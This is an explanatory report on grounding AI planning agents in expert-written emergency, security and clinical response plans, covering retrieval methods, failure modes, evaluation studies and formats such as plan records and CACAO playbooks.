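# Grounding AI planning agents in expert-written response plans: benefits, failures and checks

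## Response plans, planning agents and retrieval

A response plan is a set of instructions that experts write in advance for handling a certain type of incident. Cities keep emergency operations plans for floods and earthquakes, security teams keep playbooks for computer intrusions, health services keep clinical and outbreak guidelines, and industrial operators keep standard operating procedures for leaks and fires. A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read an incident report and draft a response within seconds. If software first finds the relevant plan and gives it to the model, the draft can draw on the plan as well as on what the model learned in training. Engineers call this grounding. Even with the plan supplied, the draft may not follow it.

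### What a response plan contains

State and local emergency planning in the United States builds on *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide that planners call CPG 101, version 3. It defines a plan as "a set of intended actions through which one expects to achieve a goal". An emergency operations plan normally has a base plan, which covers policy and organisation, and annexes for single functions such as sheltering or single hazards such as earthquakes. Procedures sit below the plan, and FEMA's rule of thumb is that plans cover the "what" and procedures the "how". For example, the plan makes the fire department responsible for putting out fires, while the department's own documents cover equipment and method. The instructions for one incident therefore tend to be spread across several documents, and a system that holds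 only the base plan may be able to identify the responsible department but not how it should do the work.

FEMA expects planners to be able to answer seven questions about each task in a plan: what the action is, who is responsible for it, when it should happen, how long it should take and how much time is available, what has to happen before it, what happens after it, and what resources the person or group responsible needs. A usable plan also needs conditions for starting and stopping, and the backing of someone with authority. The table lists the parts that matter most to a planning system, with examples from the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for civilian federal agencies.

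| Part | What it settles | Example from CISA's incident playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The fact about the incident that makes an action, or the whole plan, required | Confirmed malicious activity, where officials have declared a major incident or cannot yet reasonably rule one out |
| Action | What someone must do | Report the incident to CISA and to the agency's network defenders |
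| Responsible party | Who must do it | An incident manager, under a procedure the agency sets in advance |
| Time limit | How soon | Technology contractors must report incidents promptly |
| Order | What comes before and after | Detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, post-incident work |
| End condition | When the work is finished | Responders repeat activities as needed until they close the incident |
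| Issuing authority | Who gave the plan its force | Executive Order 14028, which ordered the playbook's development |

Triggers work at two levels. Some conditions activate the whole plan, and FEMA wants planners to state them near the front, under the plan's scope. Others govern particular actions at what FEMA calls decision points, when leaders expect to choose between courses of action. An agent can correctly judge whether to activate the plan and still misjudge whether the conditions for a particular action are met.

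*Emergency Management 101 Toolkit* (Bernal, Chamorro and colleagues, 2026), a guide for small local governments, describes a promulgation statement, signed by senior officials, that gives a response plan legal force. The statement is easy to overlook because it takes up a single page, but without a record of the signature, software cannot distinguish the plan in force from a template or an abandoned draft in the same folder.

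Public health plans have much the same structure. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) converted outbreak guidelines into records for an epidemic planner. In those guidelines, the discovery of a COVID-19 case can be a trigger, and an epidemiological investigation can be an action with a responsible institution and a time limit.

### Why a planning agent should not work from memory

A planning agent is a language model that turns an incident report into an ordered list of actions. Some agents only give the list to a person, while others can carry out part of it through connected software, for instance by sending an alert or disconnecting a computer from the network. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 70 studies in *Large language model applications in disaster management* and identified the poor conversion of situational data into usable decisions as one of three main gaps in the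 field.

A model can write a plausible flood response without being given a plan, because its training text included many manuals and published plans. The result resembles a typical plan, but the responders need their own, which differs from a typical plan for three reasons.

FEMA wants each response plan to reflect what a community will do about its own risks with the resources it has or can obtain. For example, many jurisdictions have no bomb squad, so their plans should show which neighbours would send one and under what agreement, details that general knowledge of bomb threats does not include.

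Plans also change. FEMA suggests reviewing a plan each time someone uses it and after a major incident, a big exercise, a change of elected officials or a new law. Some jurisdictions revise portions every month. Bernal and colleagues recommend a yearly review, or a quarterly one where revisions are common. The planning guide has changed too. Version 3 rescinded the 2010 version, and FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2025) now circulates under the same title. A model trained on several editions may blend them, and its output will not include an edition number.

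Many plans never reach the public. FEMA allows planning teams to protect sensitive parts of an otherwise open plan. The sources that Mao and colleagues collected include internal guidelines from national, Shanghai municipal and district bodies. A model cannot recall a document that was absent from its training text, but it can still produce a list of actions in the right format, with no sign of uncertainty. Errors in such a draft are hard to catch because a reviewer who sees, for example, a four-hour deadline has no passage to check it against and may not realize that it needs checking.

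### From guidance in the prompt to retrieval

The simplest remedy is to paste the guidance into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Goecks and Waytowich (2023), of the US Army's research laboratory, did this in an early system called DisasterResponseGPT. Its initial prompt contained information from FEMA and examples of the desired output. The user then described the scenario, objective, available teams and main problems, and the system offered three plans of action, which the user could refine by typing comments.

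Goecks and Waytowich tested the system on one fictional scenario, in which an earthquake in California sets off a landslide that blocks the only main road into a small city and destroys nearby houses. The slope may slip again. The responders have an excavation team, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team. Goecks and Waytowich ran the system on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and compared the results with one plan written by a human. All three models addressed the main problems and mostly kept to the requested format. GPT-3.5, the older of the two OpenAI models, came closest to the human plan and was the only one that also assigned a team to look for survivors beyond the blocked road.

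The test showed little more than that a prompt can shape a plan. It used one scenario and one human plan, and it did not include a version of the system without the FEMA guidance, so it could not measure how much the guidance contributed. Because the guidance was general planning advice, the test also could not show whether a model would follow a particular city's instructions.

The models could also handle at most 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), which had to cover the guidance, the conversation and the drafts. FEMA's guide alone runs to more than 120 pages. Later systems kept the documents outside the prompt and retrieved only the material relevant to each question. E-KELL (2023) drew on a network of linked facts built from government emergency manuals. SafeMate (Jiao, Park and colleagues, 2025), designed for the general public, searches emergency documents for relevant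 passages. Models now accept far longer prompts, but agencies still prefer a method that can use the latest revision of a document and cite the passage behind an answer.

 Retrieval offers both, provided that someone keeps the collection up to date.

The basic sequence has five steps, and most systems vary it only in detail.

1. **Split.** Software cuts the documents into short passages. Jiao and colleagues use passages of about 100 tokens, roughly 75 English words.
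2. **Index.** A smaller model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores each vector with its passage.
3. **Search.** The system converts the incident report or question into a vector too, and looks for the stored vectors closest to it.
4. **Place in the prompt.** The best-matching passages go into the prompt, next to the incident report and the instructions for the draft.
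5. **Generate.** The model writes its answer with those passages in view.

In the third step, Jiao and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity. For two vectors A and B, the score is (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For long manuals, SafeMate also groups related passages, summarises each group, and repeats the process on the summaries, so a search can draw on the gist of a chapter as well as a single paragraph.

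Retrieval can fail at several steps. Splitting a plan into passages, the first step, may separate an action from its condition. The search then ranks passages by their similarity to the incident, so a passage can rank highly without applying to it. A system set to return the five best matches will return five even if none applies. In the last step, the model may ignore the passages it receives.

### Fidelity, applicability and success

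People who ask whether a drafted response is "right" may be asking about fidelity, applicability or success. Fidelity is how closely the draft matches what its source plan prescribes for the incident. Applicability is whether that plan is the right one for the incident, and success is whether the response would work.

The answers can differ for the same incident. CISA states that its incident playbook does not cover lost hardware that is unlikely to cause demonstrable harm to the nation or the public. If an agent responds to the loss of one such laptop by copying the playbook's steps exactly, it scores well on fidelity but has used the wrong plan. A draft can also follow the right plan exactly and the response still fail, because the plan depends on a road that is now flooded. And a response may succeed despite a poor draft because an experienced responder ignores it.

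Each question needs different evidence. A reviewer can judge fidelity largely by comparing the draft with its source. Applicability depends on facts about the incident, some of which may be missing or wrong in the first report. For evidence of success, FEMA looks to training events, exercises and real incidents, and it warns that following a planning process "does not guarantee success". A high fidelity score is therefore not evidence that a response would save lives. Fidelity still matters because a plan reflects the judgement of people with experience and authority, and accidentally leaving out part of it seldom improves it.

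Following a plan exactly is not always the aim. FEMA describes plans as flexible and "not scripts to be followed to the letter", and expects responders to adjust them when an assumption turns out to be false. A departure here means a deliberate and recorded decision to leave the plan at some point, as distinct from a draft drifting away from it unnoticed.

### Guidance ignored, misapplied and misstructured

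A draft can fail to follow its source in three ways, which CISA's *Ransomware Response Checklist* helps to distinguish. The checklist covers attacks in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The first step is to find the affected systems and isolate them at once. The second is to power devices down, but only if they cannot be disconnected from the network. The third is to sort the systems for restoration. In the newer version of the checklist, CISA instructs readers to take these three steps in sequence.

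Guidance is **ignored** when the model would have written the same draft without it in the prompt. Such a draft can still agree closely with the checklist, since advice like isolating infected machines is common, so agreement alone does not rule this failure out. A tester has to remove a passage from the source or alter an instruction, and see whether the draft changes. Without this test, the failure may go unnoticed until the agency revises the plan and the agent's drafts don't reflect the revision.

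Guidance is **misapplied** when the agent uses it for the wrong case or follows the wrong branch. The laptop above is an example of the wrong case. An agent follows the wrong branch when it has the right checklist but misjudges which of its conditions holds, for example by ordering a server to be powered down when staff could easily have disconnected it.

Guidance is **misstructured** when the draft loses the order, conditions or responsibilities that connected the actions. Both actions in "Isolate and power down all affected systems" come from the checklist, but the draft drops the word "only", which protected evidence. Shutting a computer down erases its working memory, where traces of the attack may remain. A check that merely looked for the listed actions would pass this draft.

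The last two failures can produce the same bad instruction, but they need different repairs. An agent that kept the condition but judged it wrongly needs better facts about the incident or better reasoning from them. If the condition disappeared, better facts will not help, because the fault lies in how the system stored, retrieved or rewrote the plan. Lost responsibilities are the hardest losses of this kind to notice. FEMA wants no ambiguity about who is responsible for major tasks, and a single organisation in the lead where two share one. A draft that reads "open shelters and notify partner agencies" may list every required action and still leave each department waiting for another to begin.

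## What retrieving an expert plan adds, and when it does not help

Retrieval takes money and attention, because someone has to collect the plans, keep them current and maintain the search. A model without a plan can already write a response that looks respectable. The most direct test of whether retrieval is worth building compares the same model on the same incidents with and without the plan. Evaluations of emergency planning rarely include that comparison, so much of the useful evidence comes from related work on wildfire data, disaster reports and clinical guidelines.

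### An epidemic planner against 25 professionals

The evaluation closest to real planning work tested EpiPlanAgent, an epidemic planner that Mao and colleagues built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They recruited 25 public health and emergency professionals, who averaged 8.5 years of planning experience, and wrote 16 outbreak scenarios, two for each of eight diseases. In the manual condition, participants drew up a task list as they normally would, from internal guidelines, memory and their own document searches. In the other, they used EpiPlanAgent, which identifies the disease, looks up every stored action for it and selects the ones that fit the report. Three independent experts then compared each list with a checklist based on national guidelines. The completeness score is the share of required actions that appear in the list.

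Manual lists averaged 68.7% and took 24.5 minutes. The system's first lists averaged 78.0% in 1.8 minutes. After a round of simulated expert feedback, its revised lists averaged 82.4% in 1.5 minutes.

That still leaves out about one required action in six. The gap was similar across diseases, with average scores ranging from 79.8% for hand, foot and mouth disease to 85.1% for COVID-19. A user who saves 23 minutes of drafting therefore has to spend some of that time looking for missing actions, which is harder than checking the ones listed. The 78.0% is the better guide to an unaided draft, because nobody can count on useful feedback in the first minutes of an outbreak.

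It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because Mao and colleagues did not run DeepSeek-V3 without its stored guidelines. The professionals had guidelines too, so the experiment compares two ways of using guidance. The system might have done better because it retrieved the right actions, because it broke the conditions into small yes-or-no questions, or because a model writes long lists quickly. The completeness score favours long lists because it deducts nothing for unsupported actions, meaning those that no passage of the source prescribes. A program that printed every stored action for the disease could therefore score very well.

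The reporting is also inconsistent. Mao and colleagues describe two randomly assigned groups, but their breakdown by seniority counts all 25 people as users of the system. They also call the evaluation "pre–post", which would normally mean that the same people worked first without the system and then with it, so practice on the scenarios could explain part of the gain. The abstract puts the time saved at 93.9%, which matches the fall from 24.5 minutes to 1.5. The conclusion puts it at 61.8%, which would mean that lists took more than nine minutes with the system. The share of participants who found the system very or extremely helpful, 91.5%, is not a whole number of people out of 25. The direction of the result is believable, and the system very likely saves a lot of drafting time, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

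### The same wildfire models, bare and grounded

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, used the design that the epidemic study lacked. Their six core models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and two open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same questions twice. In the bare run it received only the task, and in the grounded run it also received one addition. The effect of the addition on a model is the difference between its two scores:

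Δ = score when grounded − score when bare

Each of the five tasks came with different added material, none of it a response plan. The results are still the best available evidence of how extra material affects current models, but they conflict.

The largest gain came on 156 questions about a database of 2.3 million US wildfire records. In both runs the models had a description of the database's columns. In the grounded run they could also query the database up to eight times in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Every model answered at most 16% of the questions correctly without grounding and at least 88.5% with it. The four proprietary models scored at least 99.4% in the grounded run. The two open-weight models made 35 errors between them, 30 of which came from guessing the database's date format.

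Staffing forecasts went the other way. Here the models had to predict how many people would be working on a fire the next day, for 300 days drawn from past fires. The grounded run added up to six similar days from earlier fires, together with what happened next. Zhao and colleagues measured the average error relative to the size of each fire's workforce:

E = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / sᵢ

In this formula, yᵢ is the number of people actually recorded, ŷᵢ is the forecast, sᵢ is the average staffing of that fire and n is the number of forecasts. An error of 50 people therefore counts for more on a small fire than on a large one. Simply repeating today's number gives an error of 0.146, and none of the six models beat that in either run. Without the past fires, the models' errors ranged from 0.157 to 0.193. Errors rose for five of the six models when they were given the past fires, three of them by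 more than chance would readily explain, and the highest error was 0.248.

A simple rule describes much of the damage to the open-weight models' forecasts. On 284 of the 300 items for one model and 259 for the other, the forecast equalled today's staffing multiplied by the median change among the examples shown. Applying that rule to every item gives an error of 0.249, much worse than assuming no change. Zhao and colleagues note that the match does not establish how the models reasoned, but a fire agency would receive the same forecasts regardless.

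They then selected examples that also matched on recent staffing changes and the fire's growth. Errors fell on all six models, and the four proprietary ones ended within 0.015 of their scores without examples, so the better examples removed most of the harm but produced no clear benefit.

### Material that holds the answer and material to reason from

The database contained the answer to every question about it, so a model only had to write a correct query and report the result. When it failed, the cause was usually mechanical, like the date formats. Estimating tomorrow's staffing for a current fire takes more judgment because records of past fires don't contain the answer. The model has to judge how similar the earlier fires are, decide how much weight they deserve, and weigh them against what it knows about the current one. It can then end up using a conspicuous number from the prompt instead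 of a better estimate.

In another of the wildfire tasks, added information improved accuracy only on questions where a fixed rule could turn it into the expected label. The six models answered multiple-choice questions about aerial photographs of fires, with or without seven numbers summarising the thermal readings. On the 48 questions where such a rule existed, adding the numbers raised accuracy from 65–79% to 77–94%. On the other 360, accuracy fell slightly for all six models, by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

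A response plan contains both details that a model can copy and conditions that someone has to assess. In EpiPlanAgent's collection, the dengue entry gives 24 hours for an epidemiological investigation, and a model can copy that into its draft. The entry also lists different responsible bodies for high-risk and low-risk outbreaks, but deciding which kind of outbreak this is depends on the incident report and somebody's judgement. Retrieval should therefore help most with deadlines, contacts, responsibilities and required steps, and less with deciding which of the plan's conditions hold.

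Files on past incidents are almost entirely material to reason from. The staffing result is a reason for an agency to test its old incident logs separately before adding them to the same collection as its plans, even though the software handles both in the same way.

### Disaster reports

In *Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports*, Kuai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on documents closer to emergency work. These reconnaissance reports, which specialist teams write after visiting disaster sites, covered 90 events, mostly earthquakes. Kuai and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to turn paragraphs of the reports into 5,776 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, then measured the share that models answered correctly.

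The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 65.1% without the reports, 83.6% with ordinary retrieval, and 94.5% with the full system, MoRA-RAG. Guessing would score about 41% on this mix of questions, so 65.1% reflects considerable knowledge or inference. Some of the other models had less, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 49.5% without the reports.

MoRA-RAG adds several steps to the basic sequence of search and answer:

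1. A model estimates which hazards the question concerns, and the system divides its search among separate collections for floods, earthquakes and so on. If the estimate is 60% flood, 30% landslide and 10% storm, the system drops the storm collection, because it falls below a 20% threshold, and takes about 33 of its 50 candidate passages from the flood reports and 17 from the landslide reports.
2. A second, slower comparison picks the five best passages.
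3. Another model decides whether those passages are enough to answer the question.
4. If they are not, the system searches the web. If that fails too, it rewrites the question and starts again, up to five times.

Kuai and colleagues added these parts to ordinary retrieval one at a time. Dividing the search by hazard raised accuracy by only about one point, web search by almost six, and rewriting the question by almost eight. Part of the 94.5% therefore depends on material from outside the collection, which matters to an agency that wants drafts based on its own plan. The average time per question rose from about 4 seconds to 20. That delay is trivial for a two-page response plan, but less so for a tool that people consult during a call.

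How the software split the reports affected accuracy more than the hazard routing did. The full system scored 90.8% with fixed-length passages. When Kuai and colleagues broke the reports into single factual statements instead, accuracy fell to 71.9%, below that of ordinary retrieval. A statement is hard to find and harder to interpret without the surrounding text, and the same is presumably true of an instruction separated from its condition.

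The effect also depended on the size of the model. The smallest, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did worse with retrieval than without it, and even worse with the full system. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions improved with retrieval and improved further with the full system.

These questions tested recall of what happened in past disasters. Answering a true-or-false question from a single paragraph is much easier than producing a complete, correctly ordered response plan, so the 29-point gain is evidence that retrieval can deliver facts, but only weak evidence that it helps with plans.

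### Clinical guidelines with and without retrieval

Clinical guidelines resemble response plans more closely, because they prescribe actions under stated conditions. Several medical studies compared the same models with and without them. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) used the official guidelines of Brazil's public health service. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used a German guideline on oral cancer. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) used 449 questions in the style of a specialist exam, and *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) used ten sets of medical questions. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant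 built for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone without internet access.

| Study | Models | Material retrieved | One main measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abonizio and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 178 Brazilian guidelines | Open questions answered correctly | 27.9% | 86.7% |
| Vollmer and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B, Mistral Small 3.2 | One German guideline | Answers containing a false or invented claim | 42% | 4% |
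| Tarabanis and colleagues | 14 models, including DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 123 guideline and textbook documents | Multiple-choice accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Mistral 7B | Research abstracts, textbooks and two collections of health questions and answers | Word overlap with reference answers, average for Llama 8B | 13.1 | 14.2 at best |
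| Ren | Gemma 4 E4B | 87 guideline documents on maternal and newborn care | Share of an expert's key facts in the answer | 32.8% | 27.9% |

The spread is wide, and much of it depends on what the model had already learned. Brazil's guidelines are national rules, written in Portuguese, that health service managers must follow, and an older mid-sized model had evidently learned little of them. With retrieval, it scored higher than every frontier model that Abonizio and colleagues ran without the guidelines, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.0%) and GPT-5.2 (78.2%). This unequal comparison doesn't show that small models are better, but it does show that the right document can raise a score more than several generations of general improvement.

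That gain also depended on the search method. When the system searched by keyword instead of by meaning, it scored 58.2% on the open questions. Keyword search did slightly better than search by meaning on a second test that used true-or-false statements, perhaps because those statements, unlike most incident reports, reused the guidelines' wording.

Retrieval adds less on material that models already know well. All 14 models that Tarabanis and colleagues tested improved on the cardiology questions, nine of them significantly. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest, gained 32.6 points, partly because it stopped defaulting to "A". DeepSeek R1, the strongest, gained about one point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, starting among the best and still rising from 76.6% to 86.0%. Vollmer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a five-point accuracy scale. The average gain was 0.64 points, but GPT-5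 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained only about half that, and their gains may have been due to chance. Both already scored near the top of the scale, so they had little room to improve.

An agency's own plan contains local and unpublished details, so it is more like the Brazilian guidelines than the cardiology textbook. Without retrieval, a stronger model will not reproduce those details any better than a weaker one.

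### Fewer inventions, and a passage to check

Retrieving a guideline sharply reduced the share of answers with a false or invented claim for every model that Vollmer and colleagues tested, including the two whose accuracy did not clearly improve. For GPT-5, the share fell from 28% to 4%. The answers also became shorter, from 484 words on average to 264.

The evidence for this is good, but the expert reviewers could tell which answers used the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to prevent this, yet the reviewers guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The researchers therefore gave more weight to search logs and to ratings from another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't told which answers used the guideline. Its ratings agreed closely with the experts', which is reassuring about the scale but means that the model could share their bias. Counts of invented material also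 depend on who makes them. In an earlier round, reviewers found it in only 1.3% of unaided answers from Mistral Small, while Claude Sonnet 5 later put the figure at 36%. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, which was the same for all five models.

A simpler benefit of retrieval is that it gives reviewers a passage to check. In the logs, between 51% and 89% of answers with retrieval, depending on the model, had a citation that matched the supplied passages. Without retrieval the figure was necessarily zero, because the models received no passages to cite.

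### When the right passage is available and the answer is no better

Ren's assistant is the clearest case of retrieval failing to improve accuracy. The test used 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, each with a list of key facts a good answer should contain. Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, included 32.8% of those facts without retrieval and 27.9% with three guideline passages in its prompt. The rate of potentially harmful answers stayed about the same.

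Poor search was not the main cause. The collection contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of the cases, or 89.4% by a stricter standard. When Ren switched to a better search model, the passages became noticeably more relevant, but the answers did not improve. On a second test, using a larger model made the loss from adding passages worse. The loss grew from 0.01 with four billion parameters to 0.10 with 33 billion, perhaps because the larger model had more knowledge of its own for the passages to displace.

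Ren attributes the failure mainly to how the model used the passages, but briefly raises another explanation, that a passage can be on the right topic without containing the facts needed to score well on the test. Nurses wrote the Kenyan cases independently of the guideline collection, so the collection may not have contained the expected answers. For the Brazilian guidelines, the German guideline and the disaster reports, the researchers derived the questions from the documents that the system would later search, so those documents always contained the answers.

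Results from Nourbakhsh and colleagues fit this explanation. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, and amateur answers from Yahoo were about as useful as medical textbooks. The main exception was a set of questions that experts had based on published biomedical research. When the system could search research abstracts, Llama 8B's score on that set rose from 21.7 to 27.4. On multiple-choice examinations, the same model's average fell from 82.8% to between 77.3% and 80.9%, depending on which collection it searched. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested no current frontier models, which may make better use of what they retrieve.

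Whether researchers wrote their test questions from the plan itself is probably the most important thing to check in any favourable result. A real incident may fall between two annexes or outside the plan altogether, so gains measured on questions taken from the plan probably show the high end of what to expect in practice.

Ren kept retrieval in the assistant anyway, because it lets a nurse trace an answer to a guideline page. That can be a sound reason, provided the people who approve the system know that the benefit is traceability. The 2026 review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* describes a similar case, in which the only retrieval system among its studies became easier to use but no more accurate.

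### Deciding for a particular agency

Retrieval is most useful when the plan contains information no model could have learned, when it changes often, or when a reviewer must be able to trace each action. It is least useful when the documents repeat general advice. For example, an agency whose plan is a lightly edited national template may find that a current model drafts nearly as well without it, and can easily test this.

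A useful trial runs the same model on a few dozen past or invented incidents in three setups: without the plan, with the retrieval system, and with the correct passages supplied by someone who knows the plan. When Vollmer and colleagues tested the third setup with DeepSeek-V3.2, the model scored 4.96 out of 5 and invented no claims. If an agency's model does much better in the third setup than in the second, the retrieval system needs work. If it does badly in both, the model is failing to use the passages it receives, and better retrieval will not help. Someone who did not write the plan should write the incidents, and some should fall outside the plan's scope, since a poor or ill-fitting plan can make a draft worse than having no plan.

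The trial should count unsupported actions as well as missing ones, so that it does not reward longer plans. It should also measure the time people need to correct a draft, which the 1.5 minutes for EpiPlanAgent does not include. In industrial troubleshooting, *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) describes a retrieval system that sometimes supplied all the steps needed to resolve a fault and sometimes only some of them. Its users still needed an expert to validate the procedure and add any missing steps.

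## Turning written plans into records an agent can use

Agencies write response plans for people, who can look up a definition in an earlier chapter or see from the layout which deadline belongs to which task. Much of this context is lost when software cuts the plan into passages. An agency can avoid the loss by converting the plan into plan records before an incident. Each plan record covers one action and has labelled fields for the action, its trigger condition, the responsible party, the time limit, the end condition and the source passage. The conversion needs care because a mistake in a record will affect every draft that relies on it.

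### From document to record

The preparation has seven steps:

1. Collect the version in force of every document the plan relies on, including annexes and procedures. The plan's owner, meaning the office that maintains it, usually has to say which files are current.
2. Extract the text together with its layout. A table cell containing "24 hours" is useless without its row and column headings, and a flowchart may need a person to describe it in words.
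3. Split the text into single actions. "Isolate the server and notify the network team" becomes two records, and each must repeat any condition that governs both.
4. Fill the fields, keeping the plan's own wording where possible. If the plan gives no deadline, the field stays empty.
5. Link each record to the document, edition, page and passage it came from.
6. Ask the owner to compare each record with its passage, and then to read through the whole plan looking for actions that have no record.
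7. Date the record and set a date for its next review.

Each record also needs labels for version, jurisdiction (the area or organisation the instruction covers) and authority (the body that issued it and whether it is binding or only advice). The sentence describing the action rarely includes these details. Without them, an agent may find a national guideline and a city's own rule on the same task and have no basis for choosing between them.

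### A dengue record, field by field

EpiPlanAgent uses records of this kind. Mao and colleagues created them from more than 40 official documents, with one file per disease and one record per action. The dengue file includes this record for an epidemiological investigation, in which health workers trace how a patient became infected. In the record, "CDC" means a Chinese centre for disease control and prevention.

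| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Epidemiological investigation |
| Trigger condition | Confirmed, suspected or clinically diagnosed case |
| Work requirement | Collect basic information, onset of illness, medical visits and laboratory results; trace activities from 14 days before onset until mosquito-proof isolation |
| Responsible party, levels A and B | The municipal CDC's infectious disease institute and the district CDC |
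| Responsible party, levels C and D | The district CDC |
| Time limit | 24 hours |
| End condition | Submission of the investigation report |

Mao and colleagues describe a case in which a 24-year-old student had confirmed dengue and officials had set the response level at B. A confirmed case meets the trigger condition, but a suspected case would be enough, so investigators need not wait for a laboratory to confirm the infection. Level B makes the municipal institute and the district CDC responsible. They have 24 hours, and the work ends when they submit the report. At level C, the district would act alone.

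The record still omits when the 24 hours begin, and it has no field for what must happen before or after the investigation. Levels A to D are defined elsewhere, so the agent has to receive the level as a separate input. The format also has no field for the source passage, date, edition or issuing body. If the national and district documents gave different deadlines, nobody could tell from the record which document the 24 hours came from.

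The missing passage matters in the student's case. The draft called for tracing over the 14 days before isolation, while the record counts the 14 days back from the onset of illness. The student fell ill on 26 July, so tracing under the record would start on 12 July. If isolation had begun on 31 July, tracing under the draft would start on 17 July and miss five days when the infection could have happened. Translation from Chinese may explain part of the difference, but a reviewer would have to search the original documents to settle this. Mao and colleagues call the underlying guidelines "pre-verified", but they do not report who compared the records with them or how many errors were found.

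### The same entry cut into fixed-length pieces

Suppose the dengue guideline gave the same information as running text, and software cut it into pieces of about 75 words, as SafeMate does. The entry has about 70 words, so it would stay in one piece only if a cut fell just before it. That would happen for roughly one in twelve possible cut positions.

Cutting the tracing instruction in the middle would leave the action and its trigger condition in the first piece. The second would begin with "until mosquito-proof isolation" and contain the responsible bodies, the deadline and the end condition, but not the word "dengue". A search for dengue could easily return the first piece and miss the second. The model would then have the instruction to investigate but not who should do it or how soon, and it might fill the gap with something typical from its training. If it received only the second piece,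 it might attach the 24 hours to another action with a different deadline. EpiPlanAgent's dengue response also includes sending out a team within 2 hours and sampling mosquitoes within 48.

Developers can reduce the damage by overlapping the pieces, cutting at headings and repeating the heading in each piece. The experiment with disaster reports showed that very small pieces don't solve the problem. A plan record is also short, but it keeps the condition, deadline and responsible party next to the action.

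### CACAO, a shared format for security playbooks

Security teams can use a standard called CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations). *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, issued by the standards body OASIS in 2023, defines a playbook as a JSON file, a text file made up of labelled fields. The first part describes the playbook, and the rest contains its steps. The eight types of step are start, end, action, a call to another playbook, steps that run in parallel, an if-condition, a loop, and a switch between several branches.

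Each step contains the identifier of the next one, and an action can lead to different steps depending on whether it succeeds or fails. In CISA's ransomware checklist, for example, staff power down a device only if they cannot disconnect it from the network. This instruction becomes a "disconnect" step that leads to sorting systems for restoration if it succeeds and to a "power down" step if it fails. Because the condition is now part of the structure, a model cannot drop it while rewriting a sentence.

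A step can also have an owner, a reference to an outside source and a timeout. The timeout sets how many milliseconds software waits before treating the step as failed and moving to whatever should happen next. It is easy to confuse with a deadline for people. If someone entered the 24-hour dengue deadline as a timeout of 86,400,000 milliseconds, the software would treat an investigation that ran an hour late as a failed step. A deadline for people is safer in the description or a custom field.

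CACAO identifies each version of a playbook by the playbook's identifier and modification time, and only the playbook's creator may update or revoke it. An organisation that edits someone else's playbook must give it a new identifier and name itself as the creator, and it should link to the original. Optional fields record when a playbook becomes valid and when it expires, and a digital signature lets the recipient detect later changes.

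The standard provides less support for recording authority and jurisdiction. The creator field names whoever generated the identifier. OASIS allows this to be a software tool, so the field is not evidence that a responsible official approved the playbook. The standard has a field for industry sector but none for jurisdiction, which an agency would have to add as a free-text label or an extension. The owner, source reference, expiry date and signature are all optional, so a playbook can satisfy the standard without the information a reviewer would most want.

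### Converting older playbooks with language models

*From Legacy to Standard* (Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could convert existing security playbooks into the CACAO format. The researchers took 40 playbooks from three security automation products, Phantom, Fortinet and Demisto, and translated ten of them by hand to serve as references. Three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, then converted the playbooks in four passes, extracting the general information, the list of steps, the details of each step, and the variables (named values such as an internet address). A program checked the output against CACAO's format rules.

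Akbari Gurabi and colleagues counted format errors and measured how closely the text fields matched the references. To compare the workflows, they used a normalised graph edit distance:

distance = cost of the edits needed to make the workflows match / total number of steps and connections in both workflows

An edit adds, removes or changes a step or a connection, and a distance of 0 means the workflows are identical. GPT-4o did best, with an average distance of about 0.15. For two workflows with ten steps and ten connections each, the total would be 40, so 0.15 would mean about six edits. That is a good first draft for a person to correct, but it has too many errors for a playbook that software will run unattended, since a single error can omit a containment step or send a failed check down the wrong branch.

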